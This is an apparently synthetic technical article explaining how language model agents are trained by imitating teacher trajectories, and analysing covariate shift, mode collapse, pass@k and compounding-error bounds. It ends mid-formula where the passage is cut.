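# Covariate shift and mode collapse in language model agents trained by imitation

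## How language model agents are trained on demonstrations

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. The model writes a command or tool call, and the surrounding software, the *harness*, executes it and returns the result to the model as text. To build a small agent, developers often run a larger, stronger model, the *teacher*, on a large set of tasks, record what it does, and train the smaller, weaker model, the *student*, to reproduce the recordings. Training only on complete teacher recordings is called *behaviour cloning*.

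Training an agent on demonstrations is simple and effective. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded command-line sessions and raised its score on a standard set of terminal tasks from 3.4% to 27.4%. But the method has two characteristic failures. The agent's own actions can lead it into situations that the recordings never contain, a problem called *covariate shift*. Its behaviour can also narrow to a few of the valid ways of doing a task, which is called *mode collapse*. Explaining either failure requires knowing what the agent conditions on when it acts and what its training rewards.

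### A repair agent at work

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of a coding agent that must make a repository work with a new release of a library. The agent runs the tests and traces a failure to a function the new release removed. It replaces that function with its apparent successor throughout the repository. A targeted test passes, but the full test suite exposes a regression, so the agent reverts the patch. It then writes a small compatibility wrapper, and all the tests pass.

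One step of this process is a *turn*: the agent's reasoning and action, followed by the environment's response. The record of a whole attempt, turn by turn, is a *trajectory*. Write $q$ for the task description, $a_t$ for what the model writes at turn $t$, and $o_t$ for what comes back. In the harness that *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes, the context only ever grows. After $t$ turns it is

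$$h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t),$$

and the model draws its next action from a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The rule $\pi$, which gives a probability to each action in each situation, is the *policy*. The history $h_t$ is the agent's *state*, and Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the state of a software agent in the same way.

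The rollback in the example shows why the state should be the agent's context and not the repository. Once the agent has reverted its patch, the files are exactly as they were before it. A policy given only the files would have the same reasons as before to apply the patch, and could keep applying and reverting it. The context, however, now holds the patch, the reasoning that led to it and the test output that showed it was wrong. The repository also contains things that the context lacks, such as files the agent has never opened. The environment therefore has a state of its own, and the agent sees only the parts that its commands have printed.

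The history includes the agent's own earlier words. If the agent misreads an error message at turn 2, its mistaken explanation is still part of the text that its actions depend on at turn 20. Reverting the code does not remove that explanation, so two agents with identical files can be in different states if only one has wrong guesses in its history. Because a long history almost never repeats word for word, any set of recordings can contain only a tiny share of the states an agent might reach.

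### The training objective

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given target outputs. For an agent, each training example is a state $h$ together with the action $a^*$ that the teacher took there. If $d$ is the distribution of states in the data, $\pi_e$ the teacher's policy and $\pi_\theta$ the student's, with adjustable weights $\theta$, the quantity to minimise is

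$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d}\;\mathbb{E}_{a^* \sim \pi_e(\cdot \mid h)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h)\big].$$

This is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, averaged over states. An action is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on $h$ and on the tokens before it. If the student gives the three tokens of an action probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the action has probability 0.36 and contributes a loss of about 1.02. Most of that loss comes from the middle token, and training pushes hardest to raise that token's probability.

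A trajectory also contains text that the teacher did not write, such as file listings, test output and error messages. Developers leave these tokens out of the loss, a step called *loss masking*. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) treat this step as routine in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*. The masked text stays in the context, so the student still learns to act on a failing test, but it isn't trained to predict the test's output. The teacher's reasoning usually stays among the targets. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), for instance, each response pairs reasoning with an action, and the student learns to produce both.

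### Forward and reverse KL

For any single state, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a^* \sim \pi_e}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h)\big] = H\big(\pi_e(\cdot \mid h)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_e(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\big).$$

The first term is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are in that state. It does not depend on the student, so training cannot change it. All that training can lower is the second term, the *forward KL divergence*,

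$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_e \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_e(a \mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}.$$

Minimising the SFT loss is therefore the same as minimising the forward KL averaged over the states in the data. The loss has no term for states outside the data, so the student's behaviour there depends on how it generalises.

Swapping the two policies gives the *reverse KL divergence*, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e)$, which weights each action by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they penalize the student's errors differently when it cannot.

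Take the repair agent just after its rollback, and suppose it has three options. The teacher is split almost evenly between two sound ones, writing the wrapper and correcting each failing call by hand, and almost never applies the broad patch again. Compare two imperfect students, with divergences in natural-log units:

| | Teacher | Spread student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a wrapper | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
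| Correct each call by hand | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Apply the broad patch again | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | | 0.31 | 1.57 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The spread student is a much better copy of the teacher by forward KL. The narrow student almost never takes an action that the teacher takes about half the time, and forward KL weights the log of the ratio 0.49/0.01 by the teacher's probability, 0.49. The narrow student is the better copy by reverse KL, which uses the student's own probabilities as weights. The action it is missing therefore barely counts, while the spread student is penalized for putting 30% of its probability on something the teacher hardly ever does. Forward KL thus heavily penalizes leaving out the teacher's actions, and reverse KL heavily penalizes adding actions the teacher rarely takes. Neither measure is right in every case. With one attempt, the narrow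 student takes a sound action 99% of the time and the spread student 70%.

SFT corresponds to minimising the forward KL divergence, which favours keeping everything the teacher does. If a fine-tuned student still narrows, the direction of the divergence is a poor explanation, and the data is a more likely one. The equivalence with forward KL holds for an average over all the actions the teacher might take in a state, but a recording contains only the action it took. Long histories hardly ever recur, so the student may never see the alternatives in that same state and has to infer the teacher's variety from similar states.

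### Keeping only the successes

The teacher sometimes fails, and most developers do not want to train on its failures. *Success filtering* removes them. Developers run the teacher on many tasks, check each result automatically, discard every trajectory that fails, and apply SFT to the rest. This method is also called rejection sampling fine-tuning or, in *FailForge* (2026), filtered behaviour cloning. For repair tasks, the check is usually a suite of unit tests. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a two-stage variant in which simple rules first remove trajectories with invalid tool calls, timeouts or no final submission, and a trained model then judges whether the remaining ones solved the issue.

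Keeping only successful trajectories can discard most of the data. Slinko and colleagues used a public collection of about 25,000 repair trajectories, of which 61% had failed. In *Marathoner* (2026), the teacher model, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses, and 40,820 trajectories passed all their tests. That is about a quarter of the total if the teacher made one attempt per task in each harness.

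The method is appealing partly because it needs only a checker and the teacher's text, so it works with commercial models whose owners do not reveal token probabilities. *CodeScout* (2026) reports that many software agents learned from successful trajectories sampled from a stronger and often closed model. Filtering also helps prevent the student from learning to copy mistakes, but it is coarse because the checker tests only the final result, while the loss applies to every turn. The library repair above would pass, so its second turn, the broad patch that broke other code, would enter the training set as an action to imitate.

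Filtering for successful attempts also changes the student's target from the teacher's policy to that policy conditioned on success. The training data then contains only states that occur in successful attempts.

### Measuring success over several attempts

The usual score for an agent is *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. For a task with success probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$.

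In practice $p$ is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into that formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use an unbiased estimator instead. Make $n \geq k$ attempts, count the $c$ that succeed, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

then average over tasks. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $n$, are all failures. With 3 successes in 10 attempts and $k=5$, the estimate is $1 - 21/252$, or 92%, where the plug-in formula gives 83%.

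Pass@k is useful here because, unlike pass@1, it is sensitive to variety in an agent's attempts. Suppose one agent solves each of two tasks half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with four attempts per task the first agent reaches 94% and the second stays at 50%. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect when they changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. They attributed this to the greater diversity of samples at higher temperatures. Pass@k is still an indirect measure of variety, because an agent that solves every task the same way each time has a perfect score.

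### The test beds

Much of the evidence on imitation-trained agents comes from a few environments. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real issues in open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one only if its code change passes tests it cannot see. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) simulates household chores in text, such as heating a potato and putting it on the countertop, and has 134 test tasks set in rooms that do not occur in training. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, which an agent can look up with a search tool. In terminal tasks, the agent types commands into a sandboxed computer and a test suite checks the outcome. The best-known set, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has 89 tasks. Task lengths vary widely. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, for example, allows five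 turns on HotpotQA, 32 on terminal tasks and 50 in ALFWorld.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified should be interpreted with caution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of 138 audited problems, and evidence that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but in July 2026 estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. Comparisons between two training recipes are more reliable than absolute scores because both students start from the same base model and share whatever it has memorised, although a teacher's demonstrations could still include fixes it had memorised. The students in this research are mostly small, from about half a billion to 32 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best agents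 of late 2026 can do.

### Which states, and which actions

The SFT loss averages over states and, within each state, over the teacher's actions. Covariate shift concerns the average over states. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* describes a terminal task that asks for a list of file names without the leading "./". The student, an eight-billion-parameter model, restated this requirement in its plan but then ran a command that kept the prefix, so the output file was wrong. The teacher's demonstration used the correct command straight away, so it contained no state with a wrong file and gave the student no example of how to repair one. The researchers obtained such an example by letting the teacher take over at that point. This idea goes back to DAgger, a method that collects teacher actions in states the student has reached.

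Mode collapse concerns the inner average, which is taken over actions in a given state. A student can lose much of the teacher's range of actions even in states that are familiar from the demonstrations. An agent can have covariate shift without mode collapse, or the reverse. For example, one agent might use both of the teacher's sound repairs in the same proportions as the teacher but fail to recover from its first typing error. Another might stay in familiar states but write a compatibility wrapper every time.

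## Covariate shift: what it is and how it is measured in agents

In statistics, *covariate shift* is a change in the inputs to a prediction problem without a change in the right answer for each input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the classifier's training data contained no cartoons.

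For an agent trained by behaviour cloning, the inputs are states and the answers are the teacher's actions. Let $d_{\pi_e}$ be the distribution of states that the teacher reaches on a set of tasks, and $d_{\pi_\theta}$ the distribution that the student reaches on the same tasks. Training lowers the student's average loss over $d_{\pi_e}$, but the student's success depends on its actions in states drawn from $d_{\pi_\theta}$. Covariate shift is the difference between these two distributions when the rule for acting well in any given state stays the same.

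The cartoons came from outside the classifier. An agent produces its own unfamiliar inputs, because each action becomes part of the next state. The probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a history $h_t$ is

$$P_\pi(h_t) = P(q)\prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1})\,P(o_i \mid h_{i-1}, a_i).$$

The teacher and student share the task distribution $P(q)$ and the environment's responses $P(o_i \mid h_{i-1}, a_i)$. They differ only in their policies $\pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1})$. A perfect copy of the teacher would therefore have no covariate shift, but any difference in how the two act changes the states that follow.

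Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this feedback with a self-driving car. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so in the recordings the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. A student that relies on this shortcut scores well on held-out recordings, but on the road, one mistaken touch of the brake makes it keep braking, and the car ends up in situations the driver never demonstrated.

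Language model agents also condition on their earlier actions and get stuck. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, show an attempt by a 32-billion-parameter student to fix a tool that checks configuration files. The student opened the faulty file early, read it and two others in blocks of 50 lines, then went back to the top and read some of them again. After 29 turns, it had still not found the bug. The researchers had GPT-5 classify this student's failures, and it labelled 58% of those without a submitted patch as loops. Small models are prone to loops in any case, so covariate shift may not be the only cause.

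### A different route without a mistake

An agent can reach states the teacher never visited without making a mistake. Lauffer points out in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that a student that takes a different approach can end up in a completely different trajectory. Suppose the teacher in the library repair always writes a compatibility wrapper, while the student corrects each failing call by hand. Both repairs are sound, but after the student's first edit, every history it sees contains edits the teacher never made.

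By the definition above, this is covariate shift, even though the student has made no mistake. The shift is harmless if the student can finish the manual repair using what it learned before fine-tuning. But if it misses one of the calls and a test fails, the recordings contain no example of what to do next.

How far the student strays matters as well. Spencer and colleagues use the ratio between how often the student and the teacher visit a state. If this ratio is at most $C$ everywhere, and $\ell(h)$ is the student's loss in state $h$, then

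$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_{\pi_\theta}}[\ell(h)] \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_{\pi_e}}[\ell(h)].$$

Suppose now that the teacher uses each repair half the time, while the student always writes the wrapper and otherwise acts like the teacher. The student visits the wrapper states twice as often, so $C$ is 2 and its average loss can at most double. Mode collapse by itself thus causes a mild covariate shift. If the teacher never corrects calls by hand and the student does, no finite $C$ exists, and a low loss on the recordings does not guarantee that the student will behave like the teacher.

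An agent can also make mistakes without any covariate shift. If it follows the teacher for 20 turns and then submits the wrong file, it has made the mistake in a state like those in its training data, and the attempt ends before the mistake can lead to an unfamiliar one.

### Failures with other causes

An agent may fail because it is given a new kind of task. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the easier groups of tasks in ALFWorld and tested them on harder, held-out groups. An agent trained to clean objects might then have to heat one. Statisticians would call this covariate shift too, but here the task distribution $P(q)$ has changed, and even the teacher would meet states that are missing from the recordings. Running teacher and student on the same tasks removes this cause from the comparison.

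Wrong demonstrations, such as the broad patch in the library repair, are a fault in the targets, and a student that repeats one has copied the teacher faithfully. A different problem arises when the right action for the same input changes, for example because a tool update breaks a command that used to work. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) calls this concept shift.

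The student may also be too weak to copy the teacher. A small model might lack the knowledge to write the teacher's patch, even from the teacher's exact history. This weakness is visible in the loss on held-out teacher trajectories, whereas covariate shift is not. In practice the two problems interact, because a weak student's errors often take it into unfamiliar states.

### Exposure bias

Researchers in text generation call the same problem at the level of single tokens *exposure bias*. A language model is trained to predict each token from text that someone else wrote, but during generation it predicts each token from text it has written itself. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) treats text generation as imitation learning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Under this framing, ordinary language model training is behaviour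 cloning. Unlike in plain text generation, part of an agent's context comes from its environment, so a signal such as a failing test can alert the agent to its error.

Arora and colleagues measured the effect in a small GPT-2 model, which continued 50-token passages from Wikipedia to a length of up to 512 tokens. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text played the part of the teacher. Let $\epsilon(l)$ be the student's average divergence from this teacher per token when the preceding text comes from the reference corpus, and $R(l)$ the total divergence over $l$ tokens when the student has written the preceding text. The excess error is

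$$\frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)}.$$

It was 61% when the model always chose the most likely token, and 25% when it sampled at a temperature of 1.2. The weights and the error on reference text were the same in both cases, and only the contexts the model generated were different.

The experiment also showed that perplexity, the standard score for how well a model predicts held-out text, was a poor guide to the errors a model accumulated when continuing its own text. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on reference text, but only 0.40 with the error per token accumulated on the model's own text.

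Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) replaced models' own openings with human-written ones and found that this helped only to a limited extent. The loss did not seem to grow as generation went on, whereas Arora and colleagues found faster-than-linear growth. Arora and colleagues' result depends on a second language model as the reference, and that model's predictions may be unreliable after repetitive text that it would rarely write. Researchers still use their measure. *DistillLens* (2026), for example, applies a modified version to distilled language models.

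### Measuring the distance in software agents

The most direct measurement of covariate shift in language model agents comes from Lauffer and colleagues. Their two students were software agents with 7 and 32 billion parameters, cloned from trajectories of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked 10 repair tasks at random and generated 50 attempts per model at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic. At each turn, they passed the history so far through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 4,096 numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.

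They then compared student and teacher one turn at a time. They drew sets of 10 embeddings for each model, fitted a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions) to each set, computed the *Fréchet distance* between every student set and every teacher set, and averaged the results. For Gaussians with means $\mu_s, \mu_e$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_s, \Sigma_e$, this distance is

$$\|\mu_s - \mu_e\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_s + \Sigma_e - 2\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_e\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right).$$

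In one dimension it reduces to $(\mu_s-\mu_e)^2 + (\sigma_s-\sigma_e)^2$, the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly, even though both students had trained on this teacher. The distance between random subsets of the teacher's own attempts, computed as a baseline, stayed close to zero throughout. The students therefore reached different histories from the teacher's, at least as the embedding model represents them, and the growth is not just due to attempts spreading out over time.

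Some growth follows from defining the state as the whole history, which keeps every earlier difference between two agents. If $D_t$ is the exact KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's distributions over $h_t$, then, leaving aside attempts that have already ended,

$$D_t = D_{t-1} + \mathbb{E}_{h_{t-1} \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{t-1})\,\|\,\pi_e(\cdot \mid h_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

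The added term is never negative, so two equally good agents with slightly different habits would move further apart by this measure for as long as they worked. The full histories cannot become more alike, so the early dip in the Fréchet distance must come from something else, such as the embedding or the sampling.

### Why distance is not harm

The two students are the best reason not to treat distance from the teacher as a measure of harm to performance. Lauffer reports that the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models diverged from the teacher by very similar amounts, yet the published SWE-bench Verified scores that Lauffer and colleagues list for them are 15.2% and 40.2%. The larger model was evidently much better at solving tasks from the states it reached.

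The same problem arises in image generation, where the Fréchet distance is a standard score. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) examined a case in which extra processing steps improved individual images, as measured by a separate quality score, but increased their distance from a reference set. Two-thirds of the increase lay along a single direction, which corresponded to simpler compositions with one main subject.

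The distance also combines changes that have different causes. In one dimension, a student whose mean has moved by 2 gets a score of 4. So does a student that has the same mean as the teacher but whose standard deviation has shrunk from 3 to 1. The first looks like drift and the second like mode collapse. The Gaussian fit can also hide differences, because distinct distributions can get the same score, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes. A teacher that alternates between two very different repairs and a student that scatters its attempts around the midpoint could have the same mean and covariance, so the distance between them would be zero.

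Ten points are also very few for 4,096 dimensions. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) describes an artificial case in 2,048 dimensions in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order. When each set has ten independent points, sampling noise in the two means alone inflates the estimate, on average, by a tenth of the combined variance of student and teacher. The teacher-only baseline accounts for this bias if the student's attempts are about as varied as the teacher's, but not if they are much more varied. Lauffer and colleagues found a similar trend with KL divergence, but this is weak confirmation. The KL formula for Gaussians requires covariance matrices that ten points cannot determine, so the calculation must involve a further approximation.

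Part of the distance may come from style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuned text-embedding models can identify with high accuracy which language model wrote a text, and that shuffling the words barely reduces this accuracy. Every turn adds the agent's prose to the history, so small differences in phrasing could add up. The teacher-only baseline does not remove this effect, because all of the teacher's attempts share one style.

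Agents probably differ in more than style, because they also have recognisable ways of working. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified which of 24 models was running a coding agent from how it checked its edits, recovered from failures and handled conflicts between tests and specifications. Their accuracy was 91% to 99%, depending on the harness. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) also finds stable differences between models across 345,667 trajectories, after controlling for task and harness. The distance between the teacher and an unrelated model that solves as many tasks would be a useful extra baseline, because it would show how far a model can be from the teacher without being less successful.

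### Predicting the teacher and completing the task

If covariate shift matters, a student could become better at predicting the teacher's actions without becoming a better agent. *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper by Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues, reports something like this. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on successful trajectories from two larger teacher models and tested it on WorkArena, a set of office tasks such as filling in forms on a business website. They compared several learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the model, on new configurations of the training tasks. The best agent came from the learning rate that made the model worst at predicting the teachers' actions.

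Caccia and colleagues suggest two causes: training only on the teachers' states, and the loss of reasoning skills that the model had before fine-tuning. Their examples fit the second better. On kinds of task absent from training, one agent did best at an early checkpoint and then got worse. It mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, and it always began by clicking a button whose identifier came from a formatting example in its prompt. Covariate shift in the sense used here cannot explain this first error, because the agent had not yet taken any action that could have caused it.

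A more recent result is similarly ambiguous. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), the teacher, Gemma 4 31B, succeeded on 53.1% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. The student models succeeded on 24.3% to 43.1% of tasks before training on the teacher's demonstrations, and on only 15.0% to 19.1% afterward. The same teacher's demonstrations helped on another benchmark. Either covariate shift or forgetting could have caused the drop, and comparing success rates does not reveal which.

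The distinction affects how developers choose between training recipes, since the loss on teacher trajectories takes much less compute to measure than a full set of agent runs. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this loss to compare ways of selecting data for coding agents. To validate this measure, the researchers had four versions of a model generate the first action on 100 tasks, and found that a lower loss was associated with text closer to the teacher's. The first action is the only one that the student's earlier choices cannot have affected, so the check doesn't show how the loss relates to success once the agent is working from its own history.

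## Whether mistakes must compound over a long task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage from a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. If language model agents behave this way, behaviour cloning is a poor way to train them for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with the ordinary SFT loss, and under some further conditions, the bound on this damage does not depend on the task's length. Both theorems are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. The second assumes that the student can represent its teacher's policy, which is the most doubtful assumption when the student is small.

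### The quadratic bound

The classic argument concerns a task of $T$ turns and a teacher that always acts the same way in the same state. It assumes that, in states the teacher reaches, the student picks a different action from the teacher's with probability $\epsilon$ at each turn. It also assumes that the student never recovers from a mistake, because the mistake leads to states the recordings do not cover, and that the student loses one point on every turn from the mistake onward. A student that makes its first mistake at turn $t$ therefore loses $T-t+1$ points.

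Until its first mistake, the student has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so it is still in the teacher's states. The chance that the first mistake comes at turn $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon$. If $\Delta$ is the number of points the student loses on average compared with the teacher, then

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With a 1% error rate over 50 turns, the bound is 0.01 × 1,275, or 12.75 lost turns. The exact value is a little lower, because a first mistake at turn $t$ requires $t-1$ correct turns before it:

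$$\sum_{t=1}^{50} 0.01 \times 0.99^{\,t-1}\,(51-t) \;\approx\; 10.9.$$

The student gets through all 50 turns without a mistake with probability $0.99^{50}$, about 60.5%. Doubling the task to 100 turns more than triples the exact loss, to about 37 turns.

Other versions of the bound have different constants. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) leaves out the turn on which the mistake happens, which gives 12.25 lost turns. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the result as $\Delta \le T^2\epsilon$, or 25 lost turns. Its $\epsilon$ is an average over turns, so the mistakes can come early. If a student averages 1% over 50 turns but makes all its mistakes on the first turn, it goes wrong there half the time and loses all 50 turns when it does. The paper also cites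 problems in which the loss does grow quadratically, so nobody can improve the bound without adding assumptions.

### Recovering from a mistake

Agents can often undo what they have done. In the library repair, the broad patch cost about three turns: one to apply it, one to run the full tests and one to revert. *Recoverability* is the property that a single wrong action does only limited damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell measure it by a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterward. If the student errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that it reaches itself, then

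$$\Delta \;\le\; u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

The proof compares policies that follow the student for some number of turns and then hand over to the teacher. Moving the handover one turn later adds at most $u\epsilon$ to the expected cost. After $T$ such moves the student does the whole task, so the total added cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u=3$, the student loses at most 1.5 turns in the 50-turn example.

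The size of $u$ depends on the environment. Duisterhof and colleagues contrast a walker on a flat field, who can easily correct a wrong step, with one on a narrow mountain ridge, who cannot. Similarly, an agent can easily recover from opening the wrong file, but not from deleting the only copy of a database. If one action can ruin everything that follows, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

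Recoverability alone does not rescue a cloned student, because $\epsilon$ now refers to the student's own states, which its training data may not contain. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which a student errs at a rate $\epsilon$ when it sees the correct previous output. When it has to rely on its own previous output, the expected number of errors over $T$ steps is

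$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2},$$

or 9.4 errors in 50 steps at a 1% error rate. The cost here is the number of wrong outputs, so a teacher who took over would stop the damage at once, and $u$ is at most 1. The student does not know how to do the same. Collecting teacher actions in the student's states, as DAgger does, is a way to lower the error rate that the linear bound depends on.

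### Why the length can drop out

The classic argument takes the error rate per turn as given. Foster and colleagues ask instead how large the errors can be after training on $n$ complete trajectories. They assume the log loss, which is the SFT loss, and *realizability*, meaning that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly. They also assume that the total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and a fixed number $R$. If the teacher is deterministic and $\Pi$ is a finite set of policies the student could become, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

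$$\Delta \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The number of turns does not appear explicitly in the bound. It could still affect the bound through $|\Pi|$, the size of the policy set, which grows with the number of turns if each turn has its own parameters. A transformer uses the same weights at every turn, so a longer task does not automatically enlarge the set.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 trajectories, $R=1$ and $\delta=5\%$, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points, whether the task takes five turns or 500. Real models have far more candidate policies. Counting every setting of eight billion 16-bit weights makes $\log|\Pi|$ about 89 billion, so the bound would rule nothing out with fewer than about 700 billion trajectories. Finer measures of complexity are possible, but the theorem is more useful for showing how the loss scales with task length than for estimating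 how large the loss is.

The proof works with whole trajectories. The student's weights affect a trajectory's probability only through the action probabilities, so adding up the log loss over turns gives the negative log-probability of the whole trajectory, plus a constant. SFT is thus maximum likelihood estimation over trajectories, and standard statistical theory bounds the *squared Hellinger distance* between the student's and teacher's trajectory distributions,

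$$D_{\text{H}}^2(P_{\theta},P_{e}) \;=\; \sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{P_{\theta}(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_{e}(\tau)}\Big)^2 \;\le\; 2\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common.

Let $\rho$ be the probability that student and teacher choose differently at least once in an attempt. For a deterministic teacher, $\rho$ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. It is the same whether the student or the teacher is acting, because both visit the same states until they first differ. The proof can therefore move from the teacher's states to the student's without loosening the bound, which is impossible with an error rate per turn. No attempt can lose more than $R$, so $\Delta \le R\rho$, and combining the inequalities gives the theorem. The proof does not assume that the student recovers, since it counts any departure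 from the teacher as a loss of $R$.

The 50-turn example shows why this does not contradict Ross and Bagnell. With a 1% error rate per turn, 39.5% of attempts contain at least one mistake if mistakes occur independently, but only 1% do if the mistakes are all in 1% of tasks, where the student gets every turn wrong. Under the conditions of the new theorem, training can leave an error rate per turn of order $1/n$ only if the mistakes are concentrated in this way. The quadratic loss arises when they are spread over many attempts.

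Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with students that had the same architecture as their teachers, which makes the problem realizable. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps left the loss roughly unchanged or slightly lower. The loss did grow with length in a third task, where a small GPT-2-style transformer had to close a sequence of brackets correctly. The researchers attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex policy, and they found that the teacher's weights grew accordingly. The bracket task is the closest of their experiments to an agent's work, because the model generates text and gets a single score at the end. In both theory and experiment, then, length need not be harmful in itself, but a long software task may also require more of the model than a short one.

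### A single score and a teacher that varies

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified score an agent once, at the end of the task, so $R=1$. A mistake can lose at most that one success, however many turns follow it. This gives $\Delta \le T\epsilon$, which is linear in $T$, whereas the classic bound is quadratic. In the 50-turn example, the loss is at most 50 percentage points, and it is exactly 39.5 points if every mistake is fatal and the teacher always succeeds. Quadratic growth requires a penalty for each turn after the mistake, as when a car is penalized for as long as it stays off the road.

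Recoverability here is the largest drop in the chance of success that one wrong action can cause if the teacher then finishes the task. If this drop is at most 10 percentage points and the student errs 1% of the time in the states its own actions lead to, its chance of success falls by at most 5 points over 50 turns.

Language model teachers usually sample their actions, however, which complicates Foster and colleagues' argument. Two runs of the same teacher can differ at the first turn, so $\rho$ is positive even for a perfect copy. For such teachers, they prove a bound of the form

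$$\Delta \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; R\log n\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

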